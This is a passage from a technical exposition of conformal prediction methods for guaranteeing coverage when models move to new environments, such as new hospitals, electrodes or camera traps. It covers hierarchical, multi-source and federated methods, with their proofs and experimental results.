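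Han and colleagues found that labelled source data were an equally uncertain guide to coverage in a new environment. They compared one shared threshold with separate thresholds for each class, all set on source data with a 90% target. When a model that recognises 60 human actions was applied to new people, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 70% to 77%. When a similar model was applied to a dataset from a different sensor, overall coverage was about 50% with either method, and coverage in the worst class was near zero. When an image classifier moved from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst of 345 classes from 46% to 62%, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. The source thresholds alone did not indicate in advance which of these results would occur.

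### How many labels are enough?

Labelled cases from the new environment make a coverage guarantee possible, provided that they are exchangeable with future cases. Split conformal prediction using only those cases then works as it does within a single hospital, with as few as nine labels for a 90% target. A small labelled sample can also help to resize prediction sets calibrated in other environments.

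Class-wise guarantees need far more. Han and colleagues propose a "target audit", which sets a separate threshold for each class from labelled target cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those cases, every class has coverage of at least 1 − α. With K classes, a finite threshold requires at least

log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α)

labels in each class, rounded up. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, this is 57 labels per class for 10 classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345 classes. A single threshold with the same confidence needed only 29 calibration cases. The audit needs more because it divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the classes, and reserves half of it for limiting how far the thresholds overshoot.

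For 60 classes, the minimum is 4,440 labels, and the sets are still large at that point. In the action-recognition data, they were 4.4 times as large as sets from ordinary class-wise conformal thresholds based on target labels when each class had 79 labels, and 2.3 times as large when each had 149. The ordinary thresholds are smaller because they do not guarantee that all classes will meet the coverage target at once.

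A few target labels can also be worse than many source labels. Ordinary thresholds computed from 19 target labels per class gave average coverage of 75.7% in the weakest tenth of classes, with 7.0 labels per prediction set. Thresholds computed from source data gave 79.3%, with 4.6 labels per set. Target labels gave better coverage only when there were about 42 or more per class.

Han and colleagues also ask how many labels it takes to bring every threshold within ε of the smallest valid one. At a fixed confidence level, the total is of order

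K log K / ε²,

so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The factor K reflects the number of thresholds, and log K is the price of getting them all right at once. They prove that a method can achieve this rate if scores near the correct thresholds are not too sparse. They also prove that no method can beat it in the worst case if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

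Random sampling requires more labels when some classes are rare. With 345 classes, 91 labels per class would total 31,395. In a simulation where class frequencies varied by a factor of ten, labelling that many random cases still left an average of 59% of the thresholds infinite.

### Using labels to find where a model fails

Labels can also show which new cases the old model handles badly. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, propose a method for a fixed classifier trained on old data. It allows any shift between the old and new populations but requires a labelled sample exchangeable with the new cases. The method uses part of this sample to train an "audit model" that predicts whether the old classifier will be right about a given input, and the rest for calibration.

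One version uses the audit model to correct the old classifier's probabilities. In a two-class problem, the classifier might predict "tumour" and the audit model might estimate a 70% chance that this prediction is right. The corrected probabilities are then 70% for "tumour" and 30% for "no tumour". Split conformal prediction with these probabilities guarantees marginal coverage, no matter how poor the audit model is.

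Another version groups cases by the audit model's output, for example those where the classifier has at most a 50% chance of being right, and uses the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to guarantee coverage in each group. These groups depend on estimated reliability. For groups based on true reliability, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · P(the audit model puts a case in the wrong group) / P(the case belongs to the group).

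At a 90% coverage target, if a group contains 20% of cases and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the guaranteed coverage for that group drops to 79%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, using a tumour classifier trained at one hospital. In the new population, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another, and the labelled sample ranged from 200 to 2,000 images. All the methods they compared reached 90% marginal coverage, but standard conformal prediction with the old classifier covered too few of the images on which that classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these images with sets of similar average size, but retraining the classifier on the new labels gave overly large sets.

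This is a milder test than a move to an entirely new hospital, since nine in ten images came from the old hospital. The mix also leaves little data about the new hospital. A sample of 200 contains only about 20 of its images, and the method has to split them between training the audit model and calibration. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, especially when labels are scarce.

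## What if the new environment is a random draw like the old ones?

If the source hospitals are a random sample from a larger population and the next hospital is another random draw from it, prediction sets can have a guarantee and still be small enough to be useful. The proof applies the rank argument for patients to hospitals instead. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends mainly on the number of hospitals, and extra patients from the same hospitals strengthen it only slightly.

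### The hierarchical model

In the simplest version of the assumption, data arise in two stages. First, an environment is drawn from a population of environments, and it determines a joint distribution of X and Y and a number of cases. Then that many cases are drawn independently from the distribution. The test environment arises in the same way as the source environments. This doesn't require knowing what the population of environments looks like or assuming, for example, that differences between hospitals follow a normal distribution.

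Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use a weaker condition called hierarchical exchangeability. Under this condition, swapping whole environments, each with all its cases, doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, and neither does swapping cases within one environment. If every environment supplies a single case, the condition reduces to ordinary exchangeability.

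### One case from each environment

Robin Dunn, Larry Wasserman and Aaditya Ramdas proposed several methods for this setting in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. The versions described here use some environments only to fit the model and the other m environments, with n₁, …, nₘ cases, for calibration.

The simplest method picks one case at random from each calibration environment, discards the rest, and runs split conformal prediction on the m remaining scores. The selected cases and the new one are each a random case from a random environment, so they are exchangeable, and coverage is at least 1 − α however few environments there are. As with patients, a 90% target requires at least nine environments for the threshold to be finite.

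This wastes most of the data, and the result depends heavily on which cases are picked. Dunn and colleagues simulated a dataset with 100 groups of 100 cases and computed a 90% interval for the same input 1,000 times. The upper limit ranged from 1.6 to 3.6.

Their remedy, repeated subsampling, draws many such subsamples, computes a p-value for each candidate outcome in each one, and keeps the outcomes whose average p-value is high enough. With 100 subsamples, the upper limit ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7. An average of valid p-values may not be valid, although twice the average always is. The original proof therefore guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%.

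Another method, called CDF pooling, uses all the cases. It computes each environment's share of scores at or below a value t, averages these shares across environments, and takes the smallest t at which the average reaches 1 − α. Every environment counts equally, whereas in an ordinary pooled threshold a hospital with many patients counts for more. The original guarantee is asymptotic. If the outcome is continuous, coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of environments grows.

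### Equal weights, plus one at infinity

Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, also weights environments equally. Its threshold q is the (1 − α)-quantile of a distribution that puts

- weight 1/((m + 1)nᵢ) on each score in calibration environment i, and
- weight 1/(m + 1) on +∞.

Each calibration environment thus has a total weight of 1/(m + 1), whether it has 50 patients or 10,000. The infinite term stands in for the test environment, whose scores are unknown. The proof shows why it is there:

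1. Imagine that we could see all the scores of the test environment. Give each of the m + 1 environments a weight of 1/(m + 1), divided equally among its cases.
2. Suppose we know all these scores and how they are grouped, but not which group is the test environment or which of its cases is the new patient. By hierarchical exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to belong to any group, and to be any case within it.
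3. The new patient's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted distribution. It lies at or below the (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Replacing the unknown scores with +∞ can only raise that quantile, so coverage can only go up.

If no two scores from different environments are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(m + 1).

The infinite term raises the threshold most when environments are few. Mallick and colleagues point out that including it amounts to taking a higher quantile of the finite scores, at level (1 − α)(m + 1)/m. In the earlier example with normal errors, two thirds of the environments are quiet (standard deviation 1) and one third are noisy (standard deviation 3). With 21 calibration environments in these proportions, each with very many cases, a plain equal-weight quantile gives a threshold of 3.13, but HCP uses the 94.3% quantile, which is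 about 4.10. With 210 environments in the same proportions, HCP's threshold is 3.21.

Lee and colleagues improve the guarantees for two of the earlier methods by relating them to HCP. CDF pooling is HCP without the infinite term, so its coverage is at least (1 − α)m/(m + 1), which for a 90% target is 81% with nine environments and 89.1% with 100. Repeated subsampling is HCP applied to resampled calibration data, so it has the full guarantee of 1 − α. Both improvements also require the sizes of the environments to be exchangeable, which the original results do not.

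The table gives these guarantees alongside coverage and average interval width from the simulation by Lee and colleagues, which had a target of 80%.

| Method | Guarantee with finitely many environments | 10 calibration environments, 2 cases each | 50 calibration environments, 5 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case per environment | 1 − α | 81.8%, width 4.82 | 80.5%, width 3.85 |
| CDF pooling | (1 − α)m/(m + 1) | 76.6%, width 4.36 | 79.5%, width 3.69 |
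| HCP | 1 − α | 85.5%, width 5.42 | 81.3%, width 3.84 |
| Repeated subsampling | 1 − α | not simulated | not simulated |

Ten environments are few enough for the choice of method to matter. With 50, it hardly does.

Dunn and colleagues also tried their methods on a study that recorded the reaction times of 18 commercial drivers over nine days of restricted sleep. They treated each driver as an environment and predicted that driver's reaction times from the data of the other 17. At a 90% target, coverage averaged 87% with CDF pooling, 94% with one case per driver and 95% with repeated subsampling. The 94% arises largely because, with 17 drivers, coverage can change only in steps of 1/18, and the lowest step above 90% is 17/18, or 94.4%.

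### Limiting how uneven coverage can be

All these methods target hierarchical coverage. In the running example, the HCP threshold therefore approaches 3.13 as the number of environments grows, and coverage in the noisy third of environments approaches 70%.

Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee when each group consists of repeated outcomes for a single input x, such as several measurements on the same patient. Their method, HCP², takes every pair of scores within a group and records the smaller one. The smaller score exceeds a threshold only when both do, which happens with probability equal to the square of the miss rate at that input. Applying HCP to the recorded scores with α² in place of α therefore ensures that the squared miss rate averages at most α².

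With α = 0.1, this means that at most a quarter of inputs can have a miss rate above 20%. Ordinary 90% coverage allows up to half. The stronger guarantee needs more groups, at least 1/α² − 1 = 99 for a finite threshold.

How much wider the intervals get depends on the model. Lee and colleagues tested HCP² on a simulated chaotic system used in climate research, with many slightly perturbed runs from each starting state. For short-range forecasts, the average interval grew from 1.49 to 1.58. For forecasts ten times further ahead, where some starting states were much harder to predict than others, it grew from 10.4 to 22.0.

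### A quantile of quantiles

Duchi and colleagues aim instead for (α, δ)-coverage, which allows at most a share δ of environments to have fewer than a fraction 1 − α of their cases covered. Their split method works as follows:

1. Choose some environments at random and fit the model on them. Keep the other m for calibration.
2. In each calibration environment i, compute the nᵢ scores and let Sᵢ be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(nᵢ + 1)⌉. This is the threshold that split conformal prediction would give using that environment alone.
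3. Sort S₁, …, Sₘ and let q be the j-th smallest, where j = ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉.
4. For each new case in the test environment, report every outcome with a score of at most q.

The proof applies the rank argument to environments. Let Sₘ₊₁ be the quantity from step 2 for the test environment, computed with the true outcomes of its n new cases. The model was fitted without data from any of the m + 1 environments, and the same formula turns each environment's data into a single number. Since the environments are exchangeable, so are these numbers. The probability that Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q is therefore at least 1 − δ.

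If Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q, then by the definition of Sₘ₊₁ at least ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ of the new cases have scores no greater than Sₘ₊₁, and so no greater than q. These cases are all covered, and they make up at least a fraction 1 − α of the n cases. If n is so small that Sₘ₊₁ is infinite, then Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q only if q is also infinite, and then all n cases are covered.

This proof does not require the cases within an environment to be exchangeable. They could be successive readings from one sensor, each depending on the last. If no two of the Sᵢ are equal, the probability that Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(m + 1), so the method is not needlessly conservative about the share of environments.

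### How many environments are enough?

The threshold is finite only if the rank j in step 3 is no larger than m, which requires

m ≥ 1/δ − 1.

The minimum is 9 calibration environments for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01, in addition to those used to fit the model. Eight hospitals are too few for δ = 0.1, even with a million patients each. With exactly nine, q is the largest of the nine Sᵢ, so the hospital where prediction is hardest determines the width of every prediction set.

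A few very small environments can make q infinite, because with α = 0.1, Sᵢ is infinite for any environment with fewer than nine cases. Using ⌈(1 − α)nᵢ⌉ as the rank in step 2 avoids this by keeping every Sᵢ finite, and the proof works equally well.

In the running example, Sᵢ is about 1.64 in a quiet environment and 4.93 in a noisy one. With many environments and δ = 0.1, the split method gives a threshold of 4.93, so its intervals are 58% wider than those from HCP, whose threshold approaches 3.13. With δ = 0.4, the split method's threshold drops to 1.64, because quiet environments make up more than 60% of the population. When environments fall into distinct types like this, a small change in δ can change the threshold a lot.

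Dunn and colleagues had already used a quantile of quantiles for hierarchical coverage, in a method called double conformal. For prediction from inputs, it gives the same threshold as the split method with α and δ each set to half the permitted error rate. To cover one new case with 90% probability, the target is therefore 95% of cases in 95% of environments. This is valid but very cautious. In a simulation without inputs, its coverage was close to 100% and its intervals averaged 7.8 to 8.6 units in length, even with 200 groups or more. The shortest interval with 90% coverage would have been about 4.7 units.

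### Using every environment twice

Splitting is costly when there are only a few environments, since those that calibrate the threshold cannot help to fit the model. Duchi and colleagues therefore propose a second method, the multi-environment jackknife-minmax:

1. For each of the m source environments, fit a model f₋ᵢ on all the others.
2. Compute the absolute errors of f₋ᵢ in environment i, and take their quantile Sᵢ as before.
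3. Let q be the ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of the Sᵢ.
4. For a new input x, report the range from the lowest of the m predictions minus q to the highest plus q.

Every environment now counts towards the required number, so nine in total are enough for δ = 0.1. However, the method has to fit m models, and it widens each interval to account for differences among their predictions.

This method also has (α, δ)-coverage, but the proof is harder because the models and the test data overlap in complicated ways. The proof compares pairs of environments among all m + 1, including the test environment. For each pair i and k, let Rᵢₖ be the error quantile in environment i of a model fitted on all the environments except those two. Environment i beats k if the smallest of i's error quantiles exceeds Rₖᵢ. An environment can therefore beat only those whose smallest error quantile is below its own, so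 at most a fraction δ of all environments can beat (1 − δ)(m + 1) others or more. By exchangeability, the test environment is one of these with probability at most δ.

The last step is to show that poor coverage makes the test environment a champion. If too few of the test environment's cases are covered, its error quantile exceeds q under all m models. At least (1 − δ)(m + 1) of the Sᵢ are no larger than q, so the test environment beats every environment that those Sᵢ came from.

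Duchi and colleagues also tried a less cautious version that takes quantiles of f₋ᵢ(x) − Sᵢ and f₋ᵢ(x) + Sᵢ instead of the lowest and highest predictions. On the electrode data described below, its intervals were shorter but reached the required coverage only when 1 − δ was large. Lee and colleagues' hierarchical jackknife+ is a similar method for a single new case. It weights the individual errors as HCP does and guarantees coverage of 1 − 2α.

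### Electrodes and camera traps

Duchi and colleagues tested both of their methods on real data. The first dataset comes from electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Scientists exposed 15 electrodes to known dopamine concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages. Each electrode supplied about 20,000 readings. Each one is an environment because electrodes differ in construction and experimental set-up.

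In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers picked five electrodes at random for training and calibration and tested on the other ten. Jackknife-minmax and the split method both covered the required share of electrodes, and jackknife-minmax gave shorter intervals. The split method had to divide the five electrodes between fitting and calibration.

The researchers set δ to 0.33 when they varied α, because with smaller values the split method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000 for every α. Splitting five electrodes in half leaves only two or three for calibration, which rules out a finite threshold for δ below 1/3 or 1/4 respectively, even with 20,000 readings per electrode. Even when the method works, δ = 0.33 is a weak guarantee, since it allows arbitrarily low coverage on a third of new electrodes.

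The second dataset contains photographs from camera traps, which passing animals trigger. The traps differ in lighting, background, camera angle and mix of species. Duchi and colleagues dropped traps with 100 images or fewer, then dropped labels that appeared at fewer than 5% of the remaining traps. This left 219 traps and 57 labels, with an average of 874 images per trap. They used 50 traps for training and calibration and 169 for testing, and repeated this 20 times.

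Here the split method gave the smaller sets. With 50 traps, it had enough to set half aside for calibration, while jackknife-minmax had to keep every label that was plausible enough under any of 50 models. The difference was not large when δ was 0.33.

Comparing the method with HCP is awkward because the guarantees differ. For each α, Duchi and colleagues chose the largest δ at which their method covered more test cases overall than its counterpart from Lee and colleagues. As expected from that choice, the sets from Duchi and colleagues' method were slightly larger. At similar overall coverage, the two families seem to produce sets of similar size, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether the user cares about single cases or whole environments.

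### Resizing with a few labels

When δ is small, the environments with the largest Sᵢ determine the threshold, and every test environment gets wide prediction sets whether it needs them or not. A few labelled cases from the test environment can show whether it is one of the difficult ones. Duchi and colleagues use them to resize the sets:

1. Suppose there are L labelled cases from the test environment. Pick L cases at random from each calibration environment too.
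2. In each environment, including the test environment, compute a high quantile of the scores of these L cases. This is the resizing factor rᵢ. Duchi and colleagues use the 95% quantile.
3. In each calibration environment, divide the remaining scores by rᵢ and compute Sᵢ from the results.
4. Find q from the Sᵢ as before, and multiply it by the test environment's own factor.

The rescaled Sᵢ are still exchangeable because every environment goes through the same procedure, so the (α, δ)-coverage guarantee still holds for the unlabelled cases.

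Sets shrink on average because rescaling makes the environments more alike. If the factors measured the noise perfectly, the thresholds in the running example would be 1.64 in quiet environments and 4.93 in noisy ones, instead of 4.93 everywhere. Real factors are less precise. With 20 or 30 labels, the conformal formula for the 95% quantile selects the largest score, and with fewer than 19 it gives infinity. The largest of 30 errors varies a lot by chance, and q has to allow for that. With 30 labels, δ = 0.1 and many calibration environments, I calculate typical thresholds of about 2.1 in quiet environments and 6.3 in noisy ones. The average over the population is about 3.5, still well below 4.93, but the noisy environments get wider intervals than before.

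Duchi and colleagues used 30 labelled readings per electrode and 20 labelled images per camera trap. Resizing reduced the average set size in both datasets while keeping the required coverage, though it helped little on the electrodes when 1 − α was close to 1. They also resized HCP's sets, using the true 95% quantile of the test environment's errors, which no user would know. Those sets became smaller too, but this shows only what perfect factors could achieve.

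Mallick and colleagues use early labels differently, and aim to cover only the next case. Adding the labelled cases to HCP as one more environment would invalidate its proof, because the number of labelled cases is fixed while the other environments' sizes vary. Their method, Generalized HCP, picks a source environment with more cases than the new one has labels, removes it from calibration, and treats the new environment as if it were the same size as the removed one. It then uses half of the labels to adjust the model's predictions to the new environment, and adds the scores from the other half to the calibration scores.

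Suppose a new hospital has ten labelled patients and the borrowed size is 30. The method uses five of the patients to adjust its predictions, which leaves 25 places for calibration scores. The other five patients fill five of these places, so the weight at infinity falls by a fifth. The prediction set covers the next patient's outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If no source environment has more than ten cases, the method reduces to split conformal prediction within the new hospital.

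### Are real environments a random sample?

Hospitals that share data usually have good electronic records and an interest in research. The next hospital to adopt a model may have neither. Mallick and colleagues assume that the identities of the groups carry no information that sets the test group apart. A user who knows that the new hospital is the only children's hospital has such information.

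The experiments above cannot show whether this matters, because random splitting made the test environments exchangeable with the others. The electrode study, for example, is meant to help measure dopamine in the brains of awake people, but an electrode in a living brain is not another draw from a population of laboratory electrodes.

The harm from a violation depends on its form. If noisy environments become more common, the threshold of 4.93 still covers 90% of cases in every environment. A small δ thus gives some protection against a change in the mix of environments, but much less against a new kind of environment, such as one where the standard deviation is 5. Resizing would help in that case if the new environment differs only in the scale of its errors, because the rescaled scores would then behave as they do elsewhere.

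Users with few environments depend most on the assumption that the new environment is a random draw like the old ones, and they can hardly check it. Once some outcomes arrive, the natural test ranks the new hospital's Sₘ₊₁ among the corresponding values for the m calibration hospitals, but its p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1). With nine calibration hospitals, even a new hospital with far larger errors than any of them gives a p-value of 0.10.

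Another difficulty is that Generalized HCP assumes an environment's size is unrelated to its distribution, which fails if large hospitals take the hardest cases. HCP allows the two to be related, as long as the same relationship holds for the test hospital. But its guarantee weights all hospitals equally, so if noisier hospitals treat more patients, coverage averaged over patients can fall below the target.

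The assumption is most credible when someone has made it true by design, for instance by drawing survey areas or camera sites at random from a list. Lee and colleagues leave open whether such a study should sample many groups with few cases each or few groups with many. But having too few groups rules out a finite threshold, however many cases each group has. With α = δ = 0.1, calibration data from eight hospitals are never enough, whereas ten patients from each of nine hospitals are, although the threshold is then the largest of all 90 errors.

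## What if the new environment is one of the old ones or a mixture of them?

A health system with three hospitals may want prediction sets that work at all three, including for patients whose records do not show which hospital they come from. The hospitals need not be a random sample of anything. Uniform coverage is enough for this, because it extends to any mixture of their patients. If a share wₖ of new cases comes from source k, which has distribution Pₖ, then

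P(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σ wₖ Pₖ(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ Σ wₖ (1 − α) = 1 − α,

because the shares add up to one. The user need not know the shares, and they can change from day to day.

The hardest source determines how large the prediction sets must be. In the running example, where the error standard deviations are 1, 1 and 3, the common threshold is about 4.93. The guarantee holds only within the convex hull of the source distributions. If the new environment has a standard deviation of 5, the same threshold covers only about 68% of cases. A guarantee outside the hull requires another assumption. Hore and colleagues, for example, assume that the distribution of Y given X is the same everywhere, and even then they guarantee only approximate coverage.

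### One p-value per source

Yang and Jin's method, Multi-Distribution Conformal Prediction (MDCP), starts from the reading of conformal prediction as a hypothesis test:

1. Split the data of each of the m sources into a training part and a calibration part with nₖ cases. Use the training parts to choose a score sₖ for each source.
2. For a new input x and a candidate outcome y, compute the usual conformal p-value separately from each source's calibration scores. Call it pₖ(y).
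3. Let p(y) be the largest of the m p-values.
4. Report every y with p(y) > α.

An outcome's largest p-value exceeds α exactly when at least one of its p-values does, so the prediction set is the union of the sources' ordinary conformal sets. If the new case comes from source k, that source's set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, and so does the union, because it includes that set. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any choice of scores.

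However, if even one source has fewer than nine calibration cases, the union at a 90% target contains every possible outcome, no matter how much data the other sources have.

### When the union is too large

Yang and Jin distinguish two situations. In one, a single source has more spread-out outcomes than the others, and its prediction set contains theirs. The running example is of this kind, and the excess coverage in its quiet environments is unavoidable.

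In the other situation, outcomes tend to fall in different places at different sources. Suppose that patients with the same inputs stay an average of 6 days at hospital A and 8 days at hospital B, and that stays at both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 day. The two 90% sets run from 4.36 to 7.64 days and from 6.36 to 9.64 days. Their union is 5.3 days long and covers 95% of patients at each hospital, because each hospital's set includes nearly all the outcomes that the other's set misses at one end. The range from 4.72 to 9.28 days is 14% shorter and still covers 90% at each hospital.

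To find the smallest valid set, fix an input x and let fₖ(y | x) be the density of the outcome in source k, or its probability if the outcome is a category. The set must contain at least 1 − α of the probability under every fₖ. Each outcome adds the same amount to the size of the set, but different amounts to the coverage in each source. Now put a price λₖ(x) ≥ 0 on coverage in source k. An outcome is worth including when the coverage it adds is worth more than its cost in size, which gives

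C*(x) = {y : Σ λₖ(x) fₖ(y | x) > 1}.

Outcomes for which the sum is exactly 1 can be in or out. The right prices are those that maximise

(1 − α) Σ λₖ(x) − ∫ max(Σ λₖ(x) fₖ(y | x) − 1, 0) dy,

where the integral becomes a sum for categories.

The weights λₖ(x) show which sources are hard to cover at x. Coverage at x is exactly 1 − α for any source with a positive weight, and at least 1 − α for the rest as a by-product of covering the others. At least one weight is always positive, so C* never covers every source more than necessary. In the example with two hospitals, both weights are about 5.7. In the running example, the quiet environments have zero weight and the noisy one has a weight of about 29. This weight is also the rate at which the set grows as the target coverage rises, so one more percentage point of coverage in the noisy environment makes the interval about 0.3 wider.

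Yang and Jin solve this problem separately at every x. No method can guarantee coverage at every x, but they use the solution only to choose a score, and they guarantee average coverage within each source. Working at each x avoids averaging set sizes over the inputs, whose distribution is unknown when the mixture is unknown. They also solve a version that averages over inputs. Its weights are constants that multiply each source's joint density of x and y, so a source has little influence at inputs it rarely produces.

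### Learning the score

The densities and weights are unknown in practice, so MDCP estimates them from the training parts:

1. Fit a model f̂ₖ of the outcome's distribution in each source, and one more for the pooled data.
2. Write each weight as a flexible nonnegative function of x, for example with splines or a small neural network. Choose the functions that maximise a sample version of the objective above, in which the pooled model helps to approximate the integral.
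3. Use s(x, y) = −Σ λ̂ₖ(x) f̂ₖ(y | x) as the score in every source.
4. Calibrate with the largest p-value, as before.

Because the sources now share one score, their sets are nested and the union is the largest of them. Poor estimates make the sets larger but do not invalidate them. Yang and Jin prove that if the estimates converge to the true densities and weights, the size of the sets converges to that of C*, apart from any outcomes where the sum is exactly 1.

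This limit seems to require one source to be the hardest to cover at almost every input. If source 1 is hardest at some inputs and source 2 at others, C* covers more than 1 − α of each source's cases overall, so calibration makes the sets smaller than C*. The smaller sets still satisfy the guarantee, which concerns only overall coverage in each source.

### How much smaller are the sets?

Yang and Jin compared MDCP with the plain union of standard single-source sets. In 120 simulated classification settings with six labels and a 90% target, the plain union covered between 94.1% and 100% of cases in its worst source. MDCP covered between 89.8% and 92.2%, and its sets were smaller by a median of 32.1%. In 120 settings with numerical outcomes, its intervals were shorter by a median of 26.3%.

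The plain union becomes less useful as sources are added. The table shows coverage in the worst source and the average number of labels per set for one series of simulations, with the same total amount of data in each row. The last column shows what the method could achieve with the true densities.

| Sources | Plain union | MDCP | MDCP with true densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1%, 2.86 labels | 90.0%, 2.19 labels | 90.1%, 1.94 labels |
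| 3 | 96.2%, 3.61 labels | 90.3%, 2.48 labels | 90.5%, 2.21 labels |
| 5 | 97.9%, 4.65 labels | 90.2%, 2.92 labels | 91.1%, 2.65 labels |
| 10 | 99.5%, 5.66 labels | 91.7%, 3.42 labels | 92.0%, 3.22 labels |

With ten sources, the plain union hardly rules out any of the six labels.

MDCP's advantage over the plain union shrinks when the sources differ in size. In another series of experiments, with 2,000 cases from each of three sources, MDCP's sets had 2.53 labels on average, against 3.78 for the plain union. With 4,800, 600 and 600 cases, they had 3.74 labels, against 4.32. Coverage in the worst source stayed at about 90%. With the true densities, the sets would have grown only from 2.26 to 2.44 labels, so most of the increase came from estimating densities from small sources. After the split into training, calibration and test data, a source with 600 cases had only about 225 for training.

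The same comparison on real data used three datasets, a 90% target and 100 random splits. One dataset contains satellite images of 62 types of site in six regions. Europe and the Americas supplied 69% of the training images, and a region called "Other" supplied 0.05%. Sets calibrated on the regions with the most data did worst elsewhere because the models fitted those regions closely, which made the sets too small for other places. Calibrating on a region with little data gave larger sets and better coverage in the worst region. MDCP's coverage in the worst region was close to 90%, and its sets were smaller than the plain union's and some of the single-source sets.

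In the data on wealth in urban and rural areas, MDCP kept coverage near 90% in the area where its coverage was lower. Its intervals were clearly shorter than those from the plain union.

The third dataset is a US survey of medical expenditure, which the models used to predict how much people use medical services. The sources were white and non-white respondents. Intervals calibrated on non-white respondents covered too few white respondents, whose use of services had a longer upper tail. Intervals calibrated on white respondents came close to the target in both groups but were very wide. MDCP's intervals were shorter than either, covered about 90% of the group with lower coverage, and could be computed without a new person's race. Some of this gain probably comes from a better score rather than from the way MDCP combines sources, since Yang and Jin suspect that the standard score is poorly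 suited to such skewed data.

### Using the expected mixture

Guarding against every mixture makes prediction sets larger than necessary for a user who knows which mixture to expect. If the noisy environment will supply 60% of new cases, a threshold of about 4.15 covers 90% of new cases overall, so the user doesn't need the 4.93 that guards against every mixture. The lower threshold also works if the noisy share turns out to be smaller, so in this example the user only needs to know an upper limit on that share. But this threshold covers only 83% of cases from the noisy environment.

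Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study this approach. If wₖ is the share of new cases expected from source k, each of that source's nₖ calibration scores gets weight wₖ/nₖ, and the threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of the weighted scores. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − max (wₖ/nₖ),

where the maximum is over sources with calibration data. The proof adapts the rank argument:

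1. Suppose the new case comes from source k. It is exchangeable with that source's calibration cases, so it can trade places with any of them.
2. A trade changes only one score with weight wₖ/nₖ, so it can shift the level of the quantile by no more than that.
3. Averaged over all possible trades in all sources, the new score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, less the largest such shift.

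If ten hospitals each have 100 calibration patients and contribute equal shares of new patients, the guaranteed coverage is 89.9%. An earlier bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, which applies however the weights are estimated, would allow coverage to fall by about four percentage points if the weights were estimated from 1,000 other patients.

With equal shares, the threshold is the same as in CDF pooling. CDF pooling guarantees only 81.8% coverage for a patient from an eleventh hospital drawn from the same population, but here the new patient comes from one of the ten hospitals already in the data.

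The user needs to know what share of new cases comes from each source, but not which source each case comes from. If the shares are unknown, the user can estimate them from a sample of new cases whose sources are known, even if their outcomes are not. With r such cases, the guarantee falls by at most another 1/(r + 1), or one percentage point for 99 cases. A source without calibration data is given an infinite score that carries the source's full weight. At a 90% target, the threshold is therefore infinite if such sources supply more than a tenth of new cases.

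One small source can reduce coverage even when the others are large. In a simulation with an 80% target, Bhattacharyya and Barber gave one source a single calibration case and the others 100 each. When there were few sources, coverage fell below the target by about as much as when every source had a single case. They placed the small source's scores close to the threshold to create this effect, and they expect average source size to matter more in typical problems.

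### When hospitals cannot share their records

*Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends conformal prediction to federated learning, where models are trained on data that stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users. It relies on an assumption called partial exchangeability, under which a new case belongs to source k with probability wₖ and then has to be exchangeable only with that source's calibration cases.

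Let cₖ(q) be the number of calibration scores in source k that are at most q. The threshold is the smallest q for which

Σ wₖ cₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Adding one to each nₖ has the same effect as giving every source one infinite score, as HCP does for the test environment. It removes the small loss in Bhattacharyya and Barber's guarantee, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

This method also needs the shares wₖ. If they are proportional to nₖ + 1, the formula reduces to pooling all the scores and taking a slightly higher rank than ordinary split conformal prediction does. For three hospitals with 100 calibration patients each, it takes the 273rd smallest of the 300 scores instead of the 271st. The guarantee then has the same weakness as any pooled threshold.

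The hospitals need to share only scores, not patient records. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) reduces the amount of shared data further by having each source send a compact summary of its scores. The method aims for coverage under a specified mixture within groups chosen in advance, such as demographic groups.

### Guessing the source from the inputs

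If the shares are unknown, it may be possible to estimate them from the inputs. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input comes from each source. One version of their method uses these probabilities as the shares wₖ in the federated formula, so each input gets its own threshold. A second version averages the probabilities over all the unlabelled test cases and uses a single threshold.

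They tested both versions on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The sources were 26 families of objects with three classes each, and the target coverage was 95%. They created 100 test environments by mixing the families in random proportions, with a few families usually dominating. Standard conformal prediction fell short of the target in some of these environments. A threshold chosen for the hardest family reached the target in all of them but far exceeded it in most. Both versions with a classifier reached the target in all 100 environments and exceeded it only slightly.

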